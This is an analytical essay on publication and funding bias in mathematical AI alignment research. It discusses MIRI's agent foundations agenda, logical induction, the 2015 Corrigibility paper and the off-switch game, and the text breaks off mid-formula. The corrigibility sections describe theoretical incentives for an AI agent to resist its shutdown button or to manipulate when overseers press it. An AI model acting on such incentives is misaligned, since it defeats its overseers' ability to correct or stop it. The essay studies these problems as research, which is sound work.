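# Publication and funding bias in mathematical research on AI alignment

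## How selection can mislead when the results are proofs

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that act as people want them to. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) split it into a normative problem, specifying how AI systems should act, and a technical problem, ensuring that they comply. Much of the technical work is experimental. Researchers train a system, change something about the training and measure how the behaviour shifts. Other work is formal, meaning that its main product is a definition, a mathematical model, a theorem or a proof. For example, a researcher might express what it means for a machine to accept correction as a condition on a mathematical agent, then try to prove that some design meets the condition or that no design can.

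Formal work is attractive because a theorem covers every system that meets its premises, including systems nobody has built yet, while an experiment covers only the models tested. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, accordingly asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". But real machines and people may meet a theorem's premises only in part, in which case the theorem is still true but does not apply to them.

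To decide where to put their effort, people who work on alignment need to estimate tractability, which is how likely a given amount of further work is to solve a problem. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, founded a nonprofit called Sequent in June 2026 because they think "alignment is not on track". They plan a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Anyone who picks such bets looks partly at how earlier attempts went, but the visible attempts are those that were written up and accepted for publication. If those are mostly the attempts that worked, the estimate of tractability will be too high.

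### Publication bias in experimental science

Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. Scargle, in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, defines it more narrowly, as a dependence on the statistical significance of the results. According to Hill, in *‘Behind Closed Drawers’*, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer effect" for publication bias in 1979. The file drawer is the finished or abandoned work that never became public.

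An experimenter who tests a treatment that does nothing still has, at the customary threshold, a 5% chance of a result that looks significant. Suppose a hundred laboratories test it, five get such a result, and only those five publish. Readers then find five papers in favour and none against. *Nothing's plenty* (2018) recalls Rosenthal's extreme case, in which this happens to a whole literature and journals hold the 5% of studies that show differences by chance while the other 95% stay in file drawers. Real literatures are presumably better than that, but Scargle argues that under almost any reasonable model a small number of lost studies is enough to produce a significant bias.

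There are decent measurements of how lopsided published results are, several of which *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects. Fanelli analysed over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share with positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. A high share alone proves little, since researchers might just be good at choosing hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept on the question and method before anyone knows the results. Positive results made up 96% of the first group and 44% of the second. (Authors may save registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so not all of that gap need be bias.)

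The best design starts from a list of everything researchers attempted. Time-Sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) keeps a complete history of every experiment it hosts, published or not. Investigators at Stanford used these records to follow 221 studies from 2002 to 2012. *Time* reported that about 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those with null results, so strong results were roughly three times as likely to be published.

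### What changes when the result is a proof

Suppose a hundred researchers try to prove the same theorem, five succeed, and only those five publish. All five papers are correct, so nobody who reads them comes to believe anything false about the theorem. In psychology, a replication can expose a lucky result, but here it would only confirm the proof. Readers may still underestimate how hard the problem was, because they see the five successes and not the 95 failures.

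One recent measure of publication bias makes the difference precise. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" for a body of literature:

$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{presented as a success} \mid \text{in the literature}] - \Pr[\text{true or replicates} \mid \text{in the literature}]$$

If 92% of the hypotheses in a literature are reported as successes and 36% hold up, which is about the share of 100 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration could replicate, the gap is 0.56. In a literature of theorems, nearly all the results hold up, so the gap nearly closes. But both percentages count only hypotheses that reached the literature, so they leave out the 95 researchers who failed. A literature of correct proofs can therefore have a gap near zero and still badly mislead its readers about which problems are hard.

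A failed proof also seems harder to publish than a failed experiment. A null result can be reported in a standard form, with an estimated effect, an error bar and a sample size, whereas a failed proof attempt leaves only notes. Those notes don't establish that the statement is false or that the next person will fail too, and the attempt has no natural end, because the researcher can always return with another idea. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, they attract few citations, and funders favour positive outcomes. They had experiments in mind, but each reason also applies to theorists, the second probably more strongly.

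### Four ways an attempt can end

Suppose the problem is to find a monitoring rule that flags every harmful plan a machine might form and no harmless one. A single serious attempt at this problem can produce a solution, meaning a rule and a proof that it meets both requirements. It can produce an impossibility theorem, meaning a proof that no rule meets both. It can produce a theorem with an idealised assumption, such as a proof that a certain rule works if the monitor already knows the machine's goals exactly. Or it can fail, producing neither a solution nor a proof that none exists.

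The words "positive" and "negative" are a poor guide to which mathematical work gets published. An impossibility theorem is a negative answer, but it is still a theorem, and journals publish it as readily as a solution. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, for example, are among the most famous results in mathematics. Only failed attempts regularly go unpublished.

Theorems with idealised assumptions do reach print. The trouble with them is how readers file them. Someone who remembers that "the monitoring problem has a solution" and forgets the proviso has moved a success from an easier problem to a harder one. There is also a perfectly respectable route by which failed attempts turn into this kind of theorem. A researcher fails at the problem as posed, adds assumptions until a proof goes through, and publishes that. Two attempts have taken place, one failed and one successful, and only the second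 leaves a paper. (How often this happens in alignment is anyone's guess. In mathematics it is an ordinary way to work.)

A case from outside alignment suggests how much it can matter which problem a proof is credited with solving. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an automated proof-search system on 353 formal statements of these problems, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, examined the nine. Some were parts or variants of a problem, so the nine statements covered seven problems, of which they count four as unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the system had settled only a variant, and the problem itself remains open. The count therefore falls from nine to four once someone checks which question each proof answers, and this can happen without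 anyone having made an error.

### The odds formula

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the true success rate on some class of problems, where a "success" is any attempt that ends in a theorem answering the stated question, including an impossibility theorem. Suppose a success reaches print with probability $a$ and a failure with probability $b$. Out of $N$ attempts, readers will on average see $Npa$ successes and $N(1-p)b$ failures. Dividing the first by the second, $N$ cancels:

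$$\text{odds of success in print} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

Suppose attempts at a class of problems succeed with probability $p$, and that successes are published with probability $a$ and failures with probability $b$. The odds of success in the published record are then the true odds times $a/b$. If failures are as likely to be published as successes, this ratio is 1 and the published record is a fair sample. If failures are never published, the ratio is infinite and every class of problems has a published success rate of 100%, so the published record carries no information about $p$.

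As an example with invented figures, suppose that researchers publish every success and one in twelve failures, so $a/b = 12$. Suppose also that they work on two classes of problem, idealised problems, which include assumptions that make them manageable, and core problems, which include the conditions that real systems would impose.

| | Attempts | Solved | True rate | Successes in print | Failures in print | Apparent rate |
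| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idealised problems | 48 | 24 | 50% | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| Core problems | 100 | 4 | 4% | 4 | 8 | 33% |

Selection makes the success rate for idealised problems look slightly less than twice as high as it is, and the rate for core problems about eight times as high. Because the same factor multiplies both odds, a careful reader would still correctly conclude that idealised problems are easier, but would overestimate how often each kind is solved. Someone who believes the 33% figure and pays for six attempts on core problems would expect two solutions. At the true rate of 4%, there is a 78% chance that all six fail.

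A reader who does not separate the classes is misled more. Of the 38 published reports, 28 are successes, so attempts on "formal alignment problems" appear to succeed 74% of the time. The true success rate is 19% over all 148 attempts and 4% for the problems that matter most.

A lack of publications on a problem is also hard to interpret. With these numbers, an attempt on a core problem leaves nothing in print with probability 0.96 × 11/12 = 0.88. Ten serious attempts on the same problem would all go unrecorded about 28% of the time, and a newcomer would reasonably conclude that nobody had tried it.

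Selection can also affect later work. Idealised problems received 48 of the 148 attempts (32%) but account for 24 of the 28 published successes (86%). If researchers allocate the next round of attempts in proportion to published successes, idealised problems will receive 86% of them. With the same total, core problems drop from 100 attempts to about 21, and the expected number of core solutions falls from four to less than one. Another round allocated the same way would raise the idealised share to about 99%.

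### Which steps are assumptions

The formula is arithmetic, but nearly all the inputs above are assumptions, including the ratio of 12. The closest measured ratio is the 3 from TESS, which would give apparent rates of 75% and 11%, still inflated but much less so. TESS hosts experiments in social science, though, and there is no particular reason for its ratio to carry over to proofs. The ratio for proofs might be higher, because a failed proof is so awkward to write up, or lower, because alignment researchers post a good deal of rough work on online forums, which the Alignment Journal counts among the field's main outlets alongside journals, conferences and workshops. This uncertainty matters a lot, because a published success rate of 33% corresponds to a true rate of 4% if the ratio is 12, 14% if it is 3, and 33% if there is no bias.

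The example also assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for both classes, which may not be true. Editors could find a failure on a famous problem more interesting than a failure on an obscure one, which would shrink the distortion where it is largest. The example also assumes that attempts can be counted. They usually can be in an experimental programme, but a theorist may think about a problem for years, and whether that makes one attempt or five is partly a matter of judgement.

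The last step, where effort follows success, needs the most caution because it is an assumption about how researchers and funders behave. It also doesn't depend on $a/b$. The 86% comes from counting successes and would be the same if every failure appeared in print, so publishing failures would not, by itself, stop the drift towards idealised problems. Someone who divided effort in proportion to the true success rates would give idealised problems 93%. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a solution of each kind is worth. In this example an attempt on an idealised problem is 12.5 times as likely to succeed, so core problems deserve the next attempt only if a core solution is worth more than 12.5 idealised ones. Those who complain of a streetlight effect, where people work where progress is easy to see, think it is worth much more than that. Missing failures do harm by hiding the true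 success rates, 50% and 4%, from everyone in that argument.

### Riedel's objection

Some people close to the field doubt that this is a serious problem. A reader asked whether the Alignment Journal would reduce publication bias by accepting papers based on their experimental setup instead of their results. Jess Riedel, one of the journal's two managing editors, thought this was probably a low priority. Riedel expects foundational and conceptual topics to be less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and compared the proposal to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. Riedel left the matter to the editorial board and asked to hear more from anyone who thinks the alignment literature has big problems of this kind.

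Riedel is almost certainly right about false findings. Preregistration stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked, but doing the same with proofs in mathematics does no harm, since the reader can check the reported proof.

A rough test of this comes from an unreleased OpenAI model, which should be less reliable than a careful human author. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had produced. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company soon withdrew three of them over a sign error and revised 14 more. That is 2.4% of the manuscripts, whereas nearly two thirds of the studies in the psychology project did not replicate. The 2.4% is surely too low, because it reflects only early checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*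 (2026) reports that a computer had verified about 42% of the main results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects some of the other proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but he also expects most of the work to be correct or fixable. So a literature of proofs contains some false findings, but few.

The objection does not address the number of attempts made, as the same release illustrates. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. Neither 722 out of 4,000 (18%) nor 372 out of 4,000 (9%) is a success rate, because one problem can yield several manuscripts and a correct but minor result is not counted. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems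 on which the model failed, which by the company's account run into the thousands. A bare total is better than none, but it does not show whether the failures cluster in particular fields, which was most of what a reader needed to know in the two-class example above.

Even if every announced proof is correct, the announcements can mislead readers about how often AI tools succeed, because failed attempts often go unreported. Mathematicians have made this complaint throughout 2026. In a January post, Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little incentive to say so, and that any such reports spread less widely. In August, Tao (2026) added in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the number of attempts behind an announced success is often undisclosed. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a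 denominator".

Where someone has kept count, the rates are low. Tao's January post praised a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven log successful and failed AI attempts on Erdős problems alike. The success rate at that time was a percentage point or two, with the successes overwhelmingly at the easy end. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance: 68 problems, chosen from 652 open ones for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem and every result reported. The best of five AI models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% and the other four solved none. (They note that a model may find an argument and fail to put it into the formal language that the test requires, so the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.)

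First Proof, by contrast, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have already solved, with short proofs they never posted online. In its second round, seven of ten problems received at least one passing grade. The two exercises also differ in models, grading and budget, so no single difference explains the whole gap between 70% and 3%. But much of the gap must come from the choice of problems, and the success rate on one class would have been a very poor guide to the other.

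Successes are also hard to count. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and reported 13 successes, but warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of proof. The 13 include cases where the system found an existing solution in the literature, and the 700 were classed as open according to the database's labels, which nobody had checked independently for each problem.

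Even less is known about human attempts. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that Tao has cautioned that many of the easier Erdős problems never received serious study, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years without anyone seriously trying to solve it. Alignment theory has the same difficulty, with even less evidence of past attempts. An AI company can log 4,000 attempts automatically, while a theorist who gives up on an idea usually keeps no record of the attempt.

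Riedel concedes part of this, acknowledging in the same discussion that selective reporting is a problem beyond journals unfairly rejecting negative results. The Alignment Journal also says it would like more negative results, and its list of what qualifies includes impossibility theorems, counterexamples, and "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason". The last item broadens the category to include some failed attempts. But many attempts end without an articulable reason, such as when the researcher runs out of ideas, money, or patience. Those attempts should count toward the total as much as any other, but they are the least likely to become papers.

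## Logical induction and the agent foundations programme at MIRI

At the end of 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, published a list of mathematical problems it wanted to solve. Because the list came before most of the results, a reader can check what became of each problem, including those that never led to a well-known paper. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda together with six supporting papers. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* gave the overview, and MIRI wrote on a web page of the same title that the papers discuss "many tractable open problems".

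"Agent foundations" is the mathematical study of what it means to reason and choose well, without reference to any particular machine. MIRI wanted to remove confusions first, as calculus and Newton's mechanics did for flight to the Moon long before anyone built a rocket that could get there. It did not expect the answers to tell engineers how to build a safe system.

### What became of the agenda's problems

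The table pairs the agenda's problems with later results, most of which come from *2018 Update* (2018) by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and from MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). The pairing is rough because some results bear on several problems.

| Problem | Question | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent reason about a world that contains the agent and is too big for it to model exactly? | New frameworks, including reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism; no settled answer |
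| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when others can predict its choice? | Functional decision theory and its relatives; still in dispute |
| Logical uncertainty | How sure should an agent be of a mathematical claim it has not proved or refuted? | Logical induction (2016), a partial solution |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more capable than itself? | Partial results; in 2018 Soares announced a solution to one early version, with the paper still to come |
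| Error tolerance | How can designers correct an agent that they built wrongly? | *Corrigibility* (2015), which reports that its proposals fall short |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what people want? | Results on how an agent can manipulate its own learning process; a new research agenda in 2020 |

So one problem has a partial solution, one has a published failure, one has an announced solution to an early version, and three have new ideas but no conclusive answer. A reader who knew only logical induction, the most famous result, would think the programme had made much more progress.

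How optimistic the picture should be also depends on what counts as a success. Nate Soares wrote that he valued results for the confusion they removed, and that outsiders would for the moment have to judge this mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. The success rate in the previous section's formula assumes that people can agree on which attempts succeeded, but in this programme they often could not.

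### How logical induction works

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every truth of arithmetic does. Whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Yet a person who has not computed the digit would sensibly give the claim that it is a 7 a probability of only 10%.

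*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one, framed in terms of a stock market. On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$ in a formal language. A share in $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price acts as a probability. A slow theorem-prover adds to the list of sentences known to be true. Each trader is a procedure that buys and sells at the posted prices and runs in polynomial time, meaning the time it needs to work out its trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

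Call an assignment of true and false to all the sentences a plausible world on day $n$ if it fits everything the theorem-prover has established by then. Let $T_i$ be a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, and let $W(\cdot)$ be what a set of holdings would be worth if the world $W$ were the real one. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

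has a lower bound but no upper bound. In words, the most it could ever lose is finite, while what it could gain grows without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

One of the paper's proofs uses this condition to show that a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. Suppose the price of some sentence kept swinging for ever, below $p - \varepsilon$ and then above $p + \varepsilon$. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least $2\varepsilon$ every time. Because it never holds more than one share, its possible loss is small and fixed, while its profit has no limit. (If it bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, its possible losses would have no limit either, and it would not count as exploiting the market.) No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price cannot keep swinging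 in this way.

To show that such prices can be computed, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders and merge them into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day. They set each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing worth buying or selling. Such prices always exist because the rules require trades to vary continuously with prices.

In the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues are unusually open about what they did not achieve. They list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner. Their algorithm has the first twelve. They designed it for only two of these, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow. It lacks the thirteenth, growing certain of a general law as confirming examples pile up, because no method can have that property along with two of the others. It also lacks the next two,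 running efficiently and concentrating on the claims that matter for a decision. The paper calls the case of the last two "interesting but unclear".

The paper therefore has three of the four endings described in the previous section. It offers a solution, cites an impossibility theorem, and depends on idealised assumptions for its solution. The guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited thinking time, with poor bounds on how long the reasoner takes to get close. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

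Logical induction answers the agenda's question of logical uncertainty in principle. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs over its present ones, which helps somewhat with Vingean reflection. It does not choose what to do or what to think about next. Logical induction also has no bearing on value specification or error tolerance, since a machine with excellent beliefs about arithmetic could have any goal.

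Counting papers would give this success too much weight, though, because it appears in at least three documents. The 2016 paper refers readers to an abridged version, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the same criterion in short form.

### Corrigibility, a failure that reached print

The agenda's work on error tolerance produced a paper that reports a failure. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that maximises a score usually has a reason to resist, because it will score less once it is off. Soares and colleagues wanted a scoring rule, or utility function, that meets five requirements:

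- The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to get the button pressed.
- Any successors or helpers it builds also obey the button.
- While nobody presses the button, it pursues its normal goal well.

Their main candidate, utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutting down. Suppose the agent takes an action $a$, after which people either press the button or leave it alone. Let $U_N$ be the agent's score for its normal goal and $U_S$ its score for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives $U_N$. If someone does, it receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

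$$\theta(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Write $q$ for the probability of a press. The agent's expected score is then

$$(1-q)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] + q\,\big(E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a] + \theta(a)\big) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a].$$

The probability $q$ no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing merely from making a press less likely. The right-hand side still has two flaws.

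First, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It therefore has no reason to spend any resources on keeping the button connected. It also has no reason to make its successors obey the button, so the proposal fails the fourth requirement.

Second, the agent can raise its expected score by influencing when people press the button. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever its project goes badly, the button stays unpressed only when the project goes well, so $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$ goes up. This gives the agent an incentive to get the button pressed, which the third requirement rules out.

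Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet every requirement, and they left the problem open. Strictly, this is a failed attempt, but I think it was publishable because the list of requirements lets a reader see exactly which one a proposal misses and why, and the next person can start from there. They don't report how many other proposals they dropped before writing the paper, so even here the total number of attempts is unknown.

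### Two grants from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, assessed the value of this research in 2016. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. According to Open Philanthropy, two of its four technical advisers read each of the four results written up as papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers, and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours on the research agenda.

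The reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with one clear exception, a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also doubted that the agenda mattered much for safety, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, though it called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. It declined to give \$1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave \$500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Most of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. They included MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, the hope of drawing more people into the field, and the funder's uncertainty about its own assessment.

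A year later, Open Philanthropy gave much more. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a grant of \$3.75 million over three years, or \$1.25 million a year. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. It also said it now worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made other grants in the area.

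A single good review can be strong evidence, even though a grant two and a half times as large per year after one visible success looks like the pattern that worries critics of science funding. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time to understand the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a reviewer is enthusiastic about valuable research 10% of the time and about worthless research 2% of the time. An enthusiastic review then multiplies the odds that the research is valuable by five, while a lukewarm review barely lowers them, multiplying them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92.

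The lukewarm reviews still have to be counted. If twelve earlier readers had all been lukewarm, the thirteen reviews together would multiply the odds by about 1.8 instead of five. A funder that kept asking until somebody was enthusiastic, and ignored the other reviews, would badly overestimate the research. Open Philanthropy did count them, writing that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical and claiming only that the research now had a more robust case for a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The lukewarm reviews should also reduce the multiplier less than in my example, because some of the 2016 readers were fairly positive and none of the eight outside reviewers had seen logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

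I therefore think the 2017 decision was a reasonable update on its stated grounds. The evidence is less clearly connected to what the money paid for. The review concerned a theorem from the 2014 agenda, while the grant was for general support. By then MIRI was moving its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research that it had begun that year, so success on one class of problem was helping to pay for work on another. Nate Soares described the new work as tackling the same sort of problem from new angles, and wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by it either. The problems may be similar, but a funder can't infer from that how hard the new ones are.

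In 2016 MIRI started a second agenda, focused on machine learning, which produced even less. Open Philanthropy had listed it among the ways the research might improve. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, says that MIRI cancelled this agenda when two researchers left. If that is right, the agenda ended because of staff turnover, and its cancellation is almost no evidence about whether the problems were tractable.

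### Research that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

Nate Soares gave several reasons for MIRI to withhold research. Insights into how to build a controllable AI system might also help others build more powerful ones, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. Researchers who worried about this were holding back their own thoughts, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they knew nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that they gained much from half-formed ideas. He acknowledged that withholding research had substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would get less feedback, find it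 harder to recruit, and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

None of these reasons involves hiding failures, but the policy still affects what an outsider can learn about tractability. If it withholds successes and failures equally, the ratio $a/b$ in the earlier formula and the apparent success rate stay the same, but there is less evidence. In the invented example of the previous section, 100 attempts on core problems led to four published successes and eight published failures. If a secrecy rule allows only one in ten of those reports to be published, an average of 1.2 remain, and about 30% of the time none do.

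MIRI's rule probably biased its published record, toward either successes or failures. Publishing a failed attempt seldom offers a specific safety benefit, so the rule would tend to keep failures unpublished. But the successes most likely to speed up AI in general would also be the ones MIRI most wanted to keep private. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

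The announced result on Vingean reflection shows how a success can drop out of view. The original problem, which MIRI calls the tiling agents problem, is how an agent that builds successors can have grounds to trust them. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had found a solution to the first version, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In its fundraiser that year, MIRI called several of its recent public results relatively small compared with this forthcoming paper. MIRI's account of its public research in 2020 doesn't mention it. Until a proof is available, a careful outsider can't count the result as either a solution or a failure.

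The same is true of a project that failed, MIRI's new research directions. They had been MIRI's largest focus since 2017, and one aim was to find an alternative to the trial-and-error training methods of modern machine learning that people could understand from the start. In MIRI's annual update of December 2020, Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

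That candour deserves credit, since few organisations announce their failures. But Soares's three explanations have different implications for other researchers. Someone else should try again if the execution was poor, but not if the theory was flawed, or at least not in the same way. Without the technical details, an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. The public record therefore shows that several years of an organisation's main effort failed, but does not clearly state what was tried.

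The policy does not seem to have left MIRI short of money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted it a further \$2,652,500 over two years, saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. MIRI's spending rose from \$1.65 million in 2015 to a little over \$7.4 million in 2020. Donors may have had private information or been backing the people more than any particular result. Either way, the growth in funding is poor evidence that the undisclosed research was going well.

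### The end of the programme and the lesson people drew

The 2020 announcement concerned the undisclosed project begun in 2017, which had largely failed, but work on agent foundations continued alongside it. That year MIRI's researchers published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. In 2021 MIRI described Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a mathematical account of time and causation, as one of its largest results to date.

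The programme at MIRI ended for a different reason. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it had been encouraged by how seriously the public and politicians were taking the risk. It also said that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". Later that year MIRI reported that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. In August, team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had not yet secured funding.

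Some researchers think MIRI's exit made its field look less tractable than it is, whereas publication bias should do the opposite. One of them, whom MIRI had once supported, made this argument in a reply to a 2024 post by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had complained that the field favours easy problems. The reply's writer holds that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations, and that many people concluded every such approach was doomed when MIRI in effect declared defeat. He or she blames much of the outcome on MIRI itself, citing an echo chamber, too little attention to earlier research and poor organisation.

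This is the testimony of one person with a stake in the approach, and I know of no survey of how many people drew that conclusion. The mechanism is plausible, though. The formula in the previous section gives every failure the same small chance of being seen, but when the best-known organisation in a field gives up, everyone hears about it. Partial results such as finite factored sets reach only a few specialists, so a well-known failure can influence people's view of the approach more than several such successes.

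MIRI's failure should surely count for more than one ordinary failed attempt, since the organisation had spent longer on these problems than almost anyone. But its projects shared leaders, methods and assumptions, so their failures are much weaker evidence than failures by several independent groups. And if the writer is right about the organisational problems, a better-run group might have done better with the same ideas. One reader asked in the newsletter's comments for a postmortem of the agent foundations work, which anyone trying to settle how much the failure should count would need.

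MIRI's stated reason for stopping also depended heavily on how soon it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. A research programme that needs 30 years would finish too late on that estimate, but could finish in time if AGI were 40 years away. MIRI concluded that this work would probably not succeed in time, which is a narrower claim than that the problems cannot be solved.

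## The off-switch game and the choice of favourable assumptions

MIRI's 2015 corrigibility paper left the shutdown problem open. A year later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, changed the assumptions and proved a theorem. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot whose goal is to serve a human, but which isn't sure what she wants, has good reason to let her switch it off. Later papers changed the assumptions again, and in most of them the guarantee fails. The game is therefore a test case for whether a theorem can make a problem look too easy even when its proof is correct and critics have published their objections.

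In the game, the robot has some action in mind, such as booking a hotel for the human, and moves first. It has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. (Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.)
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, meaning that it announces the action and waits while the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The human knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only probabilities for its value to her. Both receive the same payoff, which is the human's gain or loss.

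### Why an uncertain robot defers

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the expected loss she prevents.

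The theorem generalises this. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human. If she never errs, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

$$D = \min\big\{\, E[\max(U,0)],\; E[\max(-U,0)] \,\big\}.$$

The first term is the advantage over switching off and the second is the advantage over acting, so in the example $D$ is the smaller of 6 and 4. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 95% sure the action is good gains 0.5 by asking.

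The gain from deferring comes entirely from what the human knows. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would yield only 1, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by deferring, because it has nothing to learn from her.

Real people make mistakes, of course. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

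$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e,$$

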